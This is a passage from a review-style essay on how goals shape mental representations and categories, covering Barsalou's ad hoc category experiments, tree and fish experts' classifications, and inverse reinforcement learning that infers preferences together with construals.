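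Some of the patterns that seem to reflect an item's usefulness may instead reflect how vividly participants imagined it. People can easily picture a wooden chair in flames, but they may struggle to picture lighting a fire with a safe. The researchers told participants to imagine every item as vividly as possible, however useless it was, but couldn't check whether participants did so.

The researchers used a classification algorithm and found that the pattern for usefulness in one prefrontal region stayed the same across the two goals. The brain may therefore represent how useful a thing is on a common scale, separately from what it is useful for.

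### Changing a map or adding to it

Navigation offers another way to study the question, because neuroscientists already know a good deal about how the brain maps space. In *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus* (Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues, 2023), participants moved a figure through four connected rooms to reach two goals in succession. A cue told them how the second location depended on the first. The cue changed between two contexts, but the rooms stayed the same. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, and parts of the cortex showed map-like patterns of activity. In the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, the map was compressed, so that the locations cued as goals had more similar patterns. This distortion predicted how successfully people learned the task.

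The model that Muhle-Karbe and colleagues propose could explain why the goal appears to distort the brain's map, even if the map stays the same. In this model, the brain represents a person's current location and her next destination together. Her brain activity therefore mixes the same two codes whether she is in room 1 and about to go to room 2, or in room 2 and about to go to room 1. The two patterns look alike, although the code for each room hasn't changed. A scanner measures the combined activity of a great many neurons, so it can't easily distinguish a distorted map from two overlapping codes.

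Recordings from animals are more precise. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) studied male rats that ran through the same maze under different arrangements of goals. Neurons in the hippocampus signalled which arrangement was in force, largely independently of how they signalled the rat's position. When the researchers silenced a part of the thalamus that also carries the goal signal, the signal in the hippocampus weakened. The goal seems to add information to the representation of space without changing the underlying map.

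Other experiments do find changes in the map. The brain represents both physical space and spaces of concepts partly with a regular, grid-like code. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* reports that when people searched for a goal in a space of concepts, this code changed with distance to the goal. In rodents, too, goal locations can alter the grid. Results are also mixed for place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, according to the introduction to *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*. Some experiments found no response to goals, while in others the spots where the cells fire moved towards the goal. The outcome seems to depend on task details such as how new the goal is and how often the animal repeats the same path. In that paper's own experiment, the cells didn't respond to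 how valuable a goal was.

That last result distinguishes a goal's location from its reward. Neurons may respond to the location without responding to the size of the reward. In the formal model, multiplying the rewards can change the best construal even if the destination stays the same. None of these brain studies tested that prediction by changing the size of the reward and checking whether the representation became simpler or fuller. They therefore support the general claim that representations depend on goals more strongly than the specific trade-off between reward and mental effort in value-guided construal.

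### Losing information early or late

A person might lose a detail early, by never taking it in, or late, by failing to retain it. *Beyond Suboptimality* (Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities in experiments on colour. Participants saw 49 coloured circles for half a second and then had to say which of two or four colours was more common. Someone who expects questions only about the most common colour can ignore the other three from the start, or she can register all four and then fail to keep the useless ones in mind. In both cases, her representation will seem very simple.

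Earlier research with a similar task concluded that people can use only a summary of the picture, its most common colour, when they decide. But that colour was always among the possible answers, so people had little reason to use the others. Lee and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 30 new participants, in which the other colours mattered progressively more. They compared a model in which people keep only the colour that seems most common with models in which they keep the top two or all four.

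In the first experiment, the models fitted about equally well. In the second, two colours stood out from the rest. Someone who kept only those two could answer nearly every question, and the two-colour model fitted best. In the third, half of the questions were comparisons of the two rarest colours, and the four-colour model fitted best by a wide margin. Its AIC was on average 28 lower than the two-colour model's and 73 lower than the one-colour model's.

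People evidently can represent all four colours when they have a reason to. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of the task, because the picture changed along with the questions. The numbers of circles in each colour went from 16, 11, 11 and 11 in the first experiment to 23, 19, 6 and 1 in the third, which made the colours easier to rank. Lee and colleagues changed the numbers to make it easier to tell the models apart. Showing two groups the same pictures and asking them different questions would isolate the effect of the task.

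The second experiment also found slight evidence of rigidity. Some participants began with questions that always included the most common colour, and only later met questions that left it out. On these harder questions, they still seemed to keep just two colours. For participants who had met the harder questions first, the model with all four colours did about as well as the two-colour model. People may carry a simple representation over to a task that needs a fuller one, as they did when they ignored the notches in the mazes.

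The results don't show whether people who kept one or two colours lost the others early or late. If the loss was early, telling someone after the picture has gone that the question is about green and red won't help, but if it was late, telling her might help if she hears it soon enough. Even an early loss affects only one picture, though, whereas the corridor program may never have learned to tell the colours apart.

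The same uncertainty applies to the mazes. If attention filters out half the maze before planning begins, people may never take in the obstacles there. In the just-in-time model, a detail can go missing at either stage, because the imagined route may never meet an obstacle, or may meet one that the person then forgets. An experiment could separate the stages by letting people plan a route east, hiding the maze, and then moving the goal to the north. People who had taken in wall B but left it out of their plan could still go around it, while those who had never taken it in would walk into it.

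## Experiments on categories made for a goal

In the mazes and the ball tasks, people simplified a scene by leaving objects out. People can also simplify by treating unlike things as the same kind of thing, as the householder does with the dog and the blanket. Psychologists have studied such groupings for goals ranging from losing weight to hiding from the Mafia. One of their experiments directly tests whether an odd-looking group makes sense to people once they know its purpose.

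### Features that occur together

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues proposed that categories such as birds stand out, whatever a person's goal, because the features of things come in clusters. An animal with feathers probably flies, builds nests and has no gills. Birds therefore resemble one another closely and differ sharply from fish. Psychologists call such categories taxonomic, and Barsalou also calls them common categories.

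The members of an ad hoc category come from several of these clusters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of packing a suitcase with a shirt, a toothbrush and a book, which belong to clothing, toiletries and written materials. Someone who learns that an unseen object is a bird can guess a great deal about it. Learning only that it is in the suitcase lets her guess that it is fairly small and that its owner expects to need it, but not much else.

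For his 1983 experiments, Barsalou chose categories that cut across the clusters and that most people rarely think about. Neither criterion requires a category to serve a goal. Some of his categories, such as ways to make friends, clearly do serve one, but others, such as things that can float, are just unusual. Results about things that float may not apply to categories that people build to get something done.

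### Weak links in memory

People have thought about fruit and furniture thousands of times, which strengthens the links in memory between each category and its members. Barsalou expected these links to be much weaker for ad hoc categories, so that neither the category nor its members would readily bring the other to mind.

Twenty students wrote down the first four examples they thought of for each of nine common categories and nine ad hoc ones, which gave 80 answers per category. On average, the answers included about 20 different examples for a common category and 37 for an ad hoc one. The most popular example of a common category came from 84% of the students, compared with 56% for an ad hoc category. In a follow-up, 12 other students had 15 seconds per category and produced an average of 5.67 examples per common category and 4.22 per ad hoc category.

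Barsalou argues that category size alone doesn't explain why people's answers varied more for ad hoc categories, such as things that float, than for common ones, such as fruit. There may be more things that float than kinds of fruit, so answers could vary more even if the links in memory were equally strong. But if size were the whole explanation, there should be fewer examples at each higher level of popularity. For common categories, the number fell and then rose again at the top, because nearly everyone thought of a few familiar members. No example of an ad hoc category was that popular.

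A memory experiment with 36 students gave a similar result. Each student saw 48 words in 12 groups of four. Some students learned common categories with their names, such as "vegetables" followed by potato, corn, celery and spinach. Others learned ad hoc categories, such as "manufactured by humans" followed by telephone, helicopter, camera and refrigerator. The rest saw groups of unrelated words, such as grease, spider, admiral and copper, with no category name.

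The three sets of students recalled 58%, 42% and 33% of the words respectively. Students who had learned ad hoc categories remembered something from 7.33 of the 12 groups on average, the same number as students who had learned unrelated words, but they recalled more words from each of those groups, 2.72 compared with 2.15. When Barsalou then supplied the category names, they remembered words from 10.75 groups. The names helped, but the students had trouble thinking of them unaided.

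Most of the ad hoc categories in these tests named a property or a use, and the students had no goal that called for them. People with a goal in mind might do better. The encyclopedia entry cites later work by Ishiguro and colleagues (2025), in which organising material by ad hoc categories could improve both working and long-term memory. It also cites Soro and colleagues (2020), who found that goal-derived categories produce false memories as readily as taxonomic ones do. But in Barsalou's experiment, students who had learned ad hoc categories wrongly added fewer words than those who had learned common ones (0.92 compared with 2.42). The last two results don't necessarily conflict, because Soro and colleagues tested recognition, while Barsalou tested recall.

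### Better and worse members

The members of a category with such weak links in memory might all be equally good examples of it. State abstraction in reinforcement learning produces groups of this kind. When the corridor program merges the red and green versions of a square, neither version is a better member than the other. Barsalou tested whether ad hoc categories are also like this, or whether some members are more typical than others, as a chair is a more typical piece of furniture than a bookcase.

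In Barsalou's first experiment, 12 students read eight short stories, each followed by the name of a category and six items. They circled the items that belonged to the category and ranked all six from best to worst. In one story, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas and needs a way to avoid being killed. Moving to the mountains of Mexico is a clear member of the category, staying in Las Vegas is a clear non-member, and Barsalou included moving to Reno and moving to a remote part of Wyoming as borderline cases.

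He scored agreement about each item from 0, when half the students circled it, to 1, when all of them made the same choice. In the four sets without borderline items, agreement averaged 0.97. Five of the eight borderline items in the other sets averaged only 0.17, while everything else in those sets averaged 0.96. The students' rankings also agreed closely, averaging 0.87 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Even among clear members, where the differences were smaller, the score was 0.54. The students evidently had similar ideas about which escape plans were better, though nobody had told them what makes a good one.

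Another 24 students judged examples from the 18 categories used in the memory tests, half of them by rating and half by ranking. They agreed with each other about as well on the ad hoc categories as on the common ones, and their ratings were at least as spread out. These results contrast with those of the memory tests.

| Measure | Common categories | Ad hoc categories |
|---|---|---|
| Different examples among 80 answers | 20.3 | 37.0 |
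| Examples produced in 15 seconds | 5.67 | 4.22 |
| Words recalled without the category names | 58% | 42% |
| Words recalled with the category names | 73% | 59% |
| Agreement between people's typicality ratings | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Agreement between people's typicality rankings | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Spread of typicality ratings (standard deviation) | 1.44 | 1.65 |

Barsalou concludes that people judge how typical something is by comparing it with their idea of the category, and that they can do this as well for a new category as for a familiar one. People consider some members better examples than others even when a category has a strict definition, such as things that can float. One reason may be that a sailboat floats most of the time and a basketball only occasionally.

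These results limit the comparison with merged states, because people can still tell which of two things in the same category is more useful. If the stereo is too heavy to carry out of the burning house, the householder can move on to something else on her list.

### Naming a group with and without its purpose

Barsalou's last experiment comes closest to testing whether a purpose makes a strange grouping understandable. He gave 24 students 14 sets of four items and asked them to name a category that included all four. Eight sets came from the ad hoc categories in the first experiment, three came from common categories (fruit, birds and sports), and three were random. Half the students read a short story before each set. For the ad hoc and common sets, the story described someone in a situation where the category would be relevant, but didn't name the category.

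One of the sets was "get involved in local politics, get rich, have a garage sale, go to school". Without a story, these could easily seem like ways to succeed in life. Students in the story group first read about Martin, who has lived on the West Coast for over a year and still has no good friends there. The story makes it fairly obvious that the items are ways to make friends.

Students rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how easily they had found a name and how well it suited the items. Six judges then sorted the names by meaning. The agreement score is 1 when all the names for a set express the same idea, and lower when they express more than one.

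| Set and condition | Ease | Suitability | Sets named | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, with story | 6.33 | 6.08 | 97% | 0.90 |
| Ad hoc, without story | 4.29 | 3.43 | 83% | 0.59 |
| Common, with story | 6.83 | 6.72 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Common, without story | 6.94 | 6.83 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Random, with story | 1.31 | 1.31 | 14% | not scored |
| Random, without story | 1.97 | 1.89 | 31% | not scored |

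When students had a story, they found the ad hoc sets about as easy to name as the common ones. Without a story, they still named most of the sets, but they were less satisfied with the names and agreed less with each other. For a set with 12 names, an agreement score of 0.59 corresponds to nearly six different ideas, and 0.90 to just over two. The stories made no difference to how easily people recognised fruit or birds.

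However, the students may have taken the name from the story and hardly looked at the items. Anyone who reads about Martin's loneliness could write "ways to make friends" without seeing the list. The random sets provide a partial check. One story described a man who needed to hire programmers, and the items after it were "blue, erase, riddle, monkey". If students had named sets from the story alone, they would have named these too, but they nearly always left them blank, so they did at least notice when the items plainly failed to fit. A stricter test would pair some ad hoc sets with a plausible but wrong story and check whether students rejected it.

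Using a category also takes more than naming it. In the first experiment, students who knew the goal and the category's name agreed closely about which items belonged. In another small demonstration Barsalou reports, six people each thought of four new members for each of the eight ad hoc categories. Three judges accepted all 192 suggestions, and a fourth rejected only four. People who know what a category is for can therefore extend it to new cases in ways that others accept. Under the working definition of "alien", people must be able to do this with an abstraction for it to count as merely unfamiliar.

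These findings support the idea that people can understand one another's ad hoc categories, but they also show that examples alone are often not enough. Someone who saw only the groups a machine had formed might be confused by them for the same reason that students struggled with Martin's list. However, every student already understood the goals of making friends and staying alive, so the experiment doesn't show how much a story would help if its hero had a goal that no student had ever had.

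### Family resemblance, ideals and a dieter's list

The students agreed about which members were typical, but the basis for their judgements depended on the kind of category. For taxonomic categories, an important factor is family resemblance, a member's average similarity to the other members. Dogs are more like other mammals than dolphins are, and people consider dogs better examples of mammals.

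In two studies from his 1981 dissertation, Barsalou examined categories that cut across the usual clusters of features. Members were more typical the better they served the goal, and typicality was unrelated to family resemblance. He later called the feature that would best serve the goal an ideal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is to have no calories. According to the encyclopedia entry, Barsalou's 1985 study confirmed that closeness to an ideal predicts typicality in ad hoc categories while family resemblance does not. Typicality in goal-derived categories also rises with how often people come across something as a member of the category.

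A simple example shows how far the two measures can diverge. A dieter's list might contain an apple, a pear, celery and clear broth. Apples and pears are sweet, grow on trees, come from plants and are good to eat raw. Celery has only the last two features, and broth has none. The apple shares four features with the pear, two with the celery and none with the broth, for an average of two. The calorie figures are rounded.

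| Food | Average number of shared features | Calories per serving |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2.0 | 95 |
| Pear | 2.0 | 100 |
| Celery | 1.3 | 10 |
| Clear broth | 0 | 15 |

The fruits are the best members by family resemblance, and broth is the worst. Celery is the best by the ideal, followed closely by broth, and the fruits come last. Barsalou's findings favour the ranking by the ideal, although a dieter who eats an apple for lunch every day may come to think of apples as more typical than their calories would make them.

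An ideal can also be a feature that hardly any member has. A food with no calories would suit the diet best even if nobody had ever found one, whereas the average depends on the foods actually on the list. This may be why a newcomer often can't work out the purpose from examples. Someone who averaged the four foods would imagine something plant-like and slightly sweet, and miss the reason for the list.

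The same foods change rank when the goal changes. A hiker packing for a week in the mountains wants as many calories as she can carry, so celery drops from the top of the list to near the bottom. An observer who knows the hiker's ideal can rank new foods for her without having seen her choose any.

Barsalou proposes that people judge typicality by comparing each item with a concept that contains only the properties relevant to the goal. When they judge foods for a diet, they give no weight to colour or botanical family. The best construal in the grid likewise left out walls that could not affect the route, so research using very different methods has found a similar kind of selectivity. But Barsalou never measured mental effort, so the typicality ratings can't show whether people find the right balance between usefulness and effort.

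A single ideal may also be too simple to describe a category made for a goal. People saving belongings from a fire share a goal, but they could choose by price, sentimental value or whether the thing can be replaced, and so would rank a wedding album and a laptop differently. *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models* (Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms, 2023) presents a statistical method for inferring people's criteria from the items they choose. Knowing someone's broad goal may not be enough to understand their category, since the goal can leave open what counts as serving it well.

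The encyclopedia entry reports that ideals also help to structure categories that aren't ad hoc, including taxonomic, social and consumer categories, and that Voorspoels and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in 2013. The ideals that shape typicality for trees differ between cultural groups. The entry takes this as a sign that all categories support goals. That seems reasonable for the ranking of members, but it doesn't follow that membership changes with the goal. A farmer and a child may disagree about which animal is the best example of a mammal while agreeing on whether a dolphin is one.

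There is less evidence about how the brain handles ideals. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, a review from 2019, discusses an account in which part of the brain learns which features things share. This explains why people losing their knowledge of concepts through brain damage remember typical members longest, since those share the most features with others. An ideal may be rare, so the brain can't pick it out just by learning shared features. Some further process has to supply the goal, and the account doesn't explain how that process works.

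### Building a category from a plan

The typicality studies take the category as given, but someone with a new goal has to create one. In 1983, Barsalou considered how a goal selects the relevant properties to be one of the hardest questions in the subject. The encyclopedia entry summarises the answer he proposed in 1991.

On this account, a person starts with a frame, which is her general knowledge of an activity, organised as a set of slots to fill. A frame for a trip has slots for the destination, the transport and the things to pack. She narrows each slot with constraints, which an acceptable choice must meet, and optimisations, which rank the acceptable choices. A traveller from Glasgow might require a destination she can reach by train, and prefer one that involves as few changes as possible. The narrowed slot works as a concept that picks out a category, which might include Inverness,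 London, Brussels and Paris. She chooses one of them and can then go ahead with the plan.

The distinction between constraints and optimisations fits the typicality results well. Constraints determine which places belong to the category, and optimisations supply the ideal that makes some of them better than others. If the traveller's next trip must also be warm, Inverness no longer qualifies, but the rest of the frame stays the same. Barsalou's *Categories at the interface of cognition and action* describes such categories as a link between a person's thinking and the world. The frame contains only the idea of a destination, and the category connects that idea to actual cities.

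The traveller still needs a way of finding members, because a category she has just made has no direct links to them in memory. Barsalou suggests that people generate candidates from categories they know and test each one. Someone who wants to watch the sunset over dinner can think of the local Indian restaurants, then the seafood restaurants, and check whether each one faces west, has large windows and has a clear view. This would explain why people in the memory tests produced fewer examples of ad hoc categories in 15 seconds, since they had to check candidates instead of recalling members.

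The frame account works best when people adapt activities they already know. Few of Barsalou's students probably had a frame for escaping the Mafia, but they largely agreed in their judgments of Roy's options. Perhaps they borrowed slots from frames for moving house and for hiding. If people can combine frames this freely, the account needs to explain which frames they borrow from, which is much of the original problem.

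The account may also explain why people sometimes miss a solution. Someone who wants to mount Duncker's candle on the wall needs a category such as "things that could serve as a shelf", and the box of tacks is not an obvious member. Chrysikou, in *When Shoes Become Hammers* (2006), found that people solved problems better after training in making such categories.

### From a new category to a word

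A new category can become familiar if a person pursues the same goal repeatedly. On the first day of a diet, she may have to check every label in the cupboard to find foods she can eat. A few months later, celery and broth come to mind as soon as she thinks about lunch. Her category still cuts across the usual clusters of features, but it is no longer ad hoc because she doesn't have to build it each time. Barsalou introduced the broader term "goal-derived category" to cover both stages.

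Barsalou and Brian Ross studied this change with a surprise memory test. In other researchers' earlier experiments, people had seen a list of words and later estimated quite accurately how many belonged to each common category. Each word seems to bring its category to mind automatically, so people keep a rough count without trying. Ross and Barsalou found that people's estimates for ad hoc categories were not as accurate at first, but became as accurate as those for common categories after people had worked with the ad hoc categories repeatedly for a week. This work was unpublished and still in progress when Barsalou described it, but the result suggests that practice matters more than whether the members resemble one another.

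Some goal-derived categories are so useful that they have their own words. The encyclopedia entry's best example is "food". An apple, a salmon and a loaf of bread come from very different clusters, and many other plants and animals aren't good to eat. Foods belong together because people can eat them and expect them to be nourishing and tasty. "Buyer", "seller" and "payment" similarly name slots in the frame for buying something.

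Food is a category made for a goal, but most English speakers have never thought of it that way, having learned the word in early childhood and eaten several times a day ever since. To a visitor who never ate, the grouping would look much like a list of things to save from a fire. A description of eating would explain the grouping to her, as Martin's story did for the students. Human categories may therefore seem natural partly because people share the purposes behind them, not only because of divisions that exist in the world.

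### Are all concepts ad hoc?

Some researchers go further and call all concepts ad hoc. Casasanto and Lupyan did so in the title of a 2015 chapter, and Lisa Feldman Barrett has used the term similarly. They think people never represent a category the same way twice, because they adapt it to each situation. *Concepts and goals*, an online note to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, gives the example of an apple. Its features might include going well with caramel in one setting and looking nice in a gift basket in another. A person sitting at her desk might think of a computer.

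The encyclopedia entry accepts that concepts vary in this way but objects to calling them "ad hoc". It distinguishes how people represent a category on a given occasion from whether the category cuts across clusters of features to serve a goal. Thinking about caramel changes what comes to mind about apples, but apples still resemble one another more than the things in the suitcase do. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, and the narrower use of "ad hoc" seems better because the experiments depend on this distinction.

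These experiments also bear on how much stays the same when the goal changes. Barsalou had earlier distinguished properties that come to mind whenever people think of something from properties that come to mind only in certain contexts. People always think of a basketball as round, but they think about its ability to float only when there is water around. His naming experiment suggests that both kinds of property matter. Without a story, people gave the common sets nearly identical names, such as "fruit". With a story, they often gave more specific names, such as "John's favourite fruit", so the purpose refined the category without replacing it.

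Someone who thinks all concepts are ad hoc could answer that two people who both say "fruit" may have quite different things in mind, and a naming test can't exclude this. But in the desert island study, each item's pattern in visual areas stayed similar when the goal changed, which makes the view less plausible if it implies that nothing stable lies behind the word.

Goal-derived categories also seem to depend on stable ones. A person who needs emergency firewood normally recognises a chair as a chair before she considers burning it, and she goes back to classing it as a chair if the heating comes back on. The same chair could also be a gift or something to stand on, and Barsalou points out that it would be very distracting if seeing a chair called up all these categories at once. The stable category gives her a starting point for reaching whichever one she needs.

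This dependence limits how far the results extend to machines. The students who read about Martin already knew what a garage sale was and what it meant to get rich. They only had to learn from the story why those familiar things belonged together. If a machine grouped things that people had no stable categories for, people would have to learn how to recognise the group's members as well as its purpose. None of Barsalou's experiments tested whether a story about the purpose would help people recognise the members.

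## People with different purposes, and whether others understand them

Barsalou's students could understand Martin's list because they knew what it was like to want friends. It is less clear whether people can understand groupings that serve work they have never done. Tree specialists offer a way to test this, because park workers, landscapers and botanists may all know the same trees well but want quite different things from them.

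### Three kinds of tree expert

Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, studied 24 people in the Chicago area who worked with trees for a living. Five were taxonomists, who mainly did research and teaching. Nine were landscapers, who choose trees to suit a site, and ten were maintenance workers, who plant, prune and remove trees in parks. The same experts had sorted cards with the names of 48 local species for a study published in 1997. They grouped the trees that "go together by nature", merged their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones, and explained each group.

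Their work affected how they grouped the trees. The taxonomists made no groups based on use, and their arrangement correlated 0.97 with the scientific classification. The landscapers made the most practical groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main practical group was weed trees, which break easily, drop fruit or large leaves that clog gutters, or grow where nobody wants them. The tree of heaven, which can grow in a crack in the sidewalk, was put in a group of weed trees 14 times.

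Even so, most of the experts' groups followed biological kinds or appearance. When the landscapers reasoned about unfamiliar properties of trees, they relied on scientifically relevant relationships rather than their practical groups. A landscaper who puts a maple with the street trees still knows that it is a maple. The maintenance workers reasoned with the same groups they had made when sorting, which were already closer to the scientific ones. The experts therefore seem to have had more in common when they reasoned than when they sorted.

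### Good and bad examples of a tree

Lynch and colleagues also asked the experts to rate how good an example of a tree each species was. White oak received the highest rating and sugar maple the second highest. With other features held constant, experts gave lower ratings to weedier trees (a partial correlation of −0.59) and higher ratings to taller ones (0.54). A tree's average similarity to other trees predicted its rating less strongly (0.35). For these experts, ideals therefore mattered more than family resemblance, even though trees are a taxonomic category.

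The type of work made a modest difference to the ratings. Weediness lowered ratings in all three groups, with partial correlations between −0.45 and −0.55. Height raised landscapers' (0.57) and taxonomists' (0.60) ratings but had no reliable effect on maintenance workers' ratings (0.26). Yet the average ratings of any two groups correlated between 0.75 and 0.81, so a taxonomist could guess fairly well which trees a maintenance worker would consider good examples by consulting her own opinion.

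Purpose doesn't explain all of these results. Taxonomists don't have to sweep up fallen fruit, and they hadn't made a group for weed trees, but they still rated weedy trees as poor examples. Lynch and colleagues also couldn't identify a goal that height serves, and they suggest it matters because it distinguishes trees from shrubs. Taller trees may give better shade, but the experts rarely mentioned shade as a concern. The three groups also differed in training, so differences in their ratings could come from their knowledge rather than their goals.

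Differences in knowledge are an even bigger problem when the experts are compared with 20 university students who rated the same trees. The students' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar they were with each tree (0.88). Few of them had heard of the Amur maple, but they rated it the best example, probably because they assumed it was like other maples. The experts ranked it 46th out of 48. The students had no practical goals for trees and also knew very little about them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of goals from the effect of knowledge.

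The sharpest contrast in purpose comes from local ecologists, whom the researchers didn't test. To them, a weed tree is one that invades a natural ecosystem and may destroy it. The sugar maple is the experts' second-best tree, but the ecologists count it as a weed. It can grow in the shade and block the sun that oak seedlings need, which makes it a pest to someone who wants to save an oak wood.

A landscaper can understand the ecologists' category as soon as she hears what they are trying to protect, but to apply it to a new species she also has to know how that species behaves in a wood. An experiment that reveals a machine's purpose to participants should therefore also check that they know enough about the things the machine sorts.

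### Comparing cultures without comparing expertise

Differences between cultures can look like differences in purpose. The Itzaj Maya of Guatemala regard the wild turkey as a "true" bird because it is beautiful and tasty, whereas American students choose small perching birds such as sparrows. But the Itzaj also know far more about the birds around them than the students do.

Some patterns of thought are shared despite these differences. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, asked Itzaj Maya and American students how far they would generalise a new fact. A student might read that all trout have a certain enzyme and rate how likely all fish are to have it. The Itzaj heard similar questions about unfamiliar diseases. Both groups generalised readily to categories such as trout and oak, but much less readily to broader ones such as fish and tree.

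The researchers had expected the students to generalise further, since American students in earlier studies had treated "tree" and "fish" as the most natural categories in other tasks. They suspect that the two groups agreed for different reasons. The Itzaj could draw on experience of the forest, while the students may have relied on language, inferring from names like "red oak" and "white oak" that oaks belong together. Two people can therefore make the same inference from different knowledge, and an observer who tests only a few familiar cases may not notice.

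A better comparison of cultures would match people for expertise. Medin, Ross and colleagues did this in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, which compared experienced amateur fishers from two neighbouring communities in Wisconsin, one Menominee (a Native American people) and one European American. Both groups fished the same kinds of rivers and lakes in all seasons, for much the same species and with much the same methods. A later article by Medin, Ross and colleagues, *Why Folkbiology Matters* (2006), reports that the Menominee experts had fished for an average of 44 years and the European American experts for 37.5.

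Fifteen Menominee and fifteen European American experts sorted 44 local species of fish. The two groups broadly agreed, with a single shared pattern accounting for 57% of the variation in their sorting. But the Menominee experts also tended to group fish by habitat, while the European Americans relied more on categories related to their goals as fishers. When the researchers asked both groups to sort the fish by habitat, this difference disappeared.

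That last result is some of the best evidence that people can use a way of organising things that they don't normally choose. The European American experts only needed to be told which principle to follow, but they could draw on what they already knew about where each fish lived.

A second task supports the same point in more detail. The researchers asked 15 experts from each group about all 210 possible pairs of 21 species, and whether either fish in each pair affected the other. Of the relations that at least 70% of either group reported, 85% were common to both groups, 14% came only from the Menominee and 1% only from the European Americans. The Menominee experts considered the whole life of a fish, from spawn to adult, while the European Americans mostly considered adult fish, the ones they try to catch.

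The experts had little time to think, about 10 seconds per pair. In a follow-up with 14 people from each group, the researchers used 34 pairs and allowed about 30 seconds for each. The European Americans reported 29.3 relations on average, compared with 17.3 for the same pairs in the faster task, and more of their answers involved spawn. The Menominee experts' lead fell from 64% to 11%, which was no longer statistically significant. The groups were small, so a real difference in knowledge could remain, but most of the original gap evidently came from what each group thought of first.

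### Where purpose ends and culture begins

Medin and colleagues argue that culture, not purpose, explains these differences in organisation. The two groups had fished in similar ways for decades, so they should have thought alike if their ideas about fish depended only on the fish and on what they did with them. Cultural beliefs, such as that every fish has a role to play, may instead have drawn the Menominee experts' attention to relations between species.

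But fishing for food mattered more to the Menominee, and fishing for sport mattered more to the European Americans. When 14 experts from each group ranked 15 species by importance, the Menominee ranked trout higher, and the European Americans ranked the muskie higher. The muskie is the largest game fish in the area, and catching one brings prestige. The researchers call these differences trends and doubt that catching a few species more often would change how someone organises all the others. That seems right, but wanting to eat one's catch could still affect how a person thinks about fish in general.

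Culture is also hard to separate from purpose when purpose includes what people try to bring about across their tasks, because a custom can belong to a culture and also express a purpose. Menominee and European American fishers both want to conserve fish, but the Menominee emphasise wasting nothing, while many European Americans return their catch to the water. One local club expels any member who causes the death of a single muskie. Some Native Americans see catching fish only to release them as disrespectful.

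An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning the purpose. Researchers could teach a group of students the same facts about 48 trees, then ask half to plan a city street and the other half to restore a wood. If the two halves sorted the trees differently, neither knowledge nor culture could be the reason. Each half could then try to sort new trees as the other half would, with or without being told its task.

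### Neighbours who misjudge one another

The fishers could use each other's way of organising fish, but they were much worse at judging each other's aims. Medin and colleagues compared the values of 15 Menominee and 17 European American experts with what each group believed about the other. The two groups generally shared values and goals but perceived large differences. The European Americans' beliefs about the Menominee were especially inaccurate.

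The same article describes a similar mistake in Guatemala. The Itzaj generally thought that the Q'eqchi', another Maya group, damaged the forest less than Spanish-speaking immigrants did. In fact, the immigrants had learned a good deal from the Itzaj and looked after the forest better than the Q'eqchi' did.

These mistakes complicate the idea that people understand one another's abstractions because they know one another's purposes. Neighbours who have fished nearby waters for decades can still be wrong about what the others want. The researchers think the stereotypes in Wisconsin come partly from differences in how the groups conceive of nature. If so, representing nature differently can make people misjudge one another's purposes, even when they share them.

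### Inferring a preference and a construal together

An observer who isn't told what someone wants has to infer it from what she does. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine version of this task, a program infers which rewards would make a person's observed actions sensible.

The standard method assumes that the person sees the situation as it is and plans well, apart from some random errors. Rane and colleagues, who ran the study of walkers and notched blocks, show how this assumption can lead to the wrong answer. They imagine a woman called Alice who wants coffee and much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard enclosed by buildings. She could walk through some of them, but she doesn't know they are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the unlocked doors will wrongly conclude that she prefers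 the fast-food restaurant.

A better observer considers what Alice wants and what she has in mind at the same time. With R for her rewards and c for her construal, the calculation is

P(R, c | path) ∝ P(path | R, c) × P(R, c)

The last term is how plausible each combination of rewards and construal was before the observer saw anything. The term before it is the probability that someone with those rewards and that construal would take the path Alice took. To calculate it, the observer works out the plan that would suit those rewards if that construal were accurate, then multiplies the probabilities that the plan gives each of Alice's steps. This inference reverses value-guided construal, which starts with a person's reward and predicts what she will represent and do.

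An example with invented numbers shows how the two observers reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that 95% of the time Alice goes to the place she likes best among those she thinks she can reach, and 5% of the time she goes to the other place. The observer sees only where she goes, and first considers all four combinations in the table equally likely. On Monday and Wednesday, Alice is near the enclosed bakery and goes to the fast-food restaurant. On Tuesday, she is in another part of town, where a branch of the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes to the bakery.

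| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked doors? | Probability of her three choices | Observer's final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0024 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.8574 | 90.25% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0451 | 4.75% |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0451 | 4.75% |

The observer who considers all four rows is 90.5% sure that Alice prefers the bakery. An observer who assumes that she knows about the doors considers only the first and third rows, and so is 95% sure that she prefers fast food. Seeing her do the same thing every week would only make this observer more confident, because they don't consider that she may not have noticed a door.

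Without Tuesday's trip, even the better observer would think Alice about twice as likely to prefer fast food as the bakery, because both of the fast-food rows fit the other two trips and only one of the bakery rows does. To separate what someone wants from what she overlooks, an observer has to see her in a situation where the overlooked detail makes no difference.

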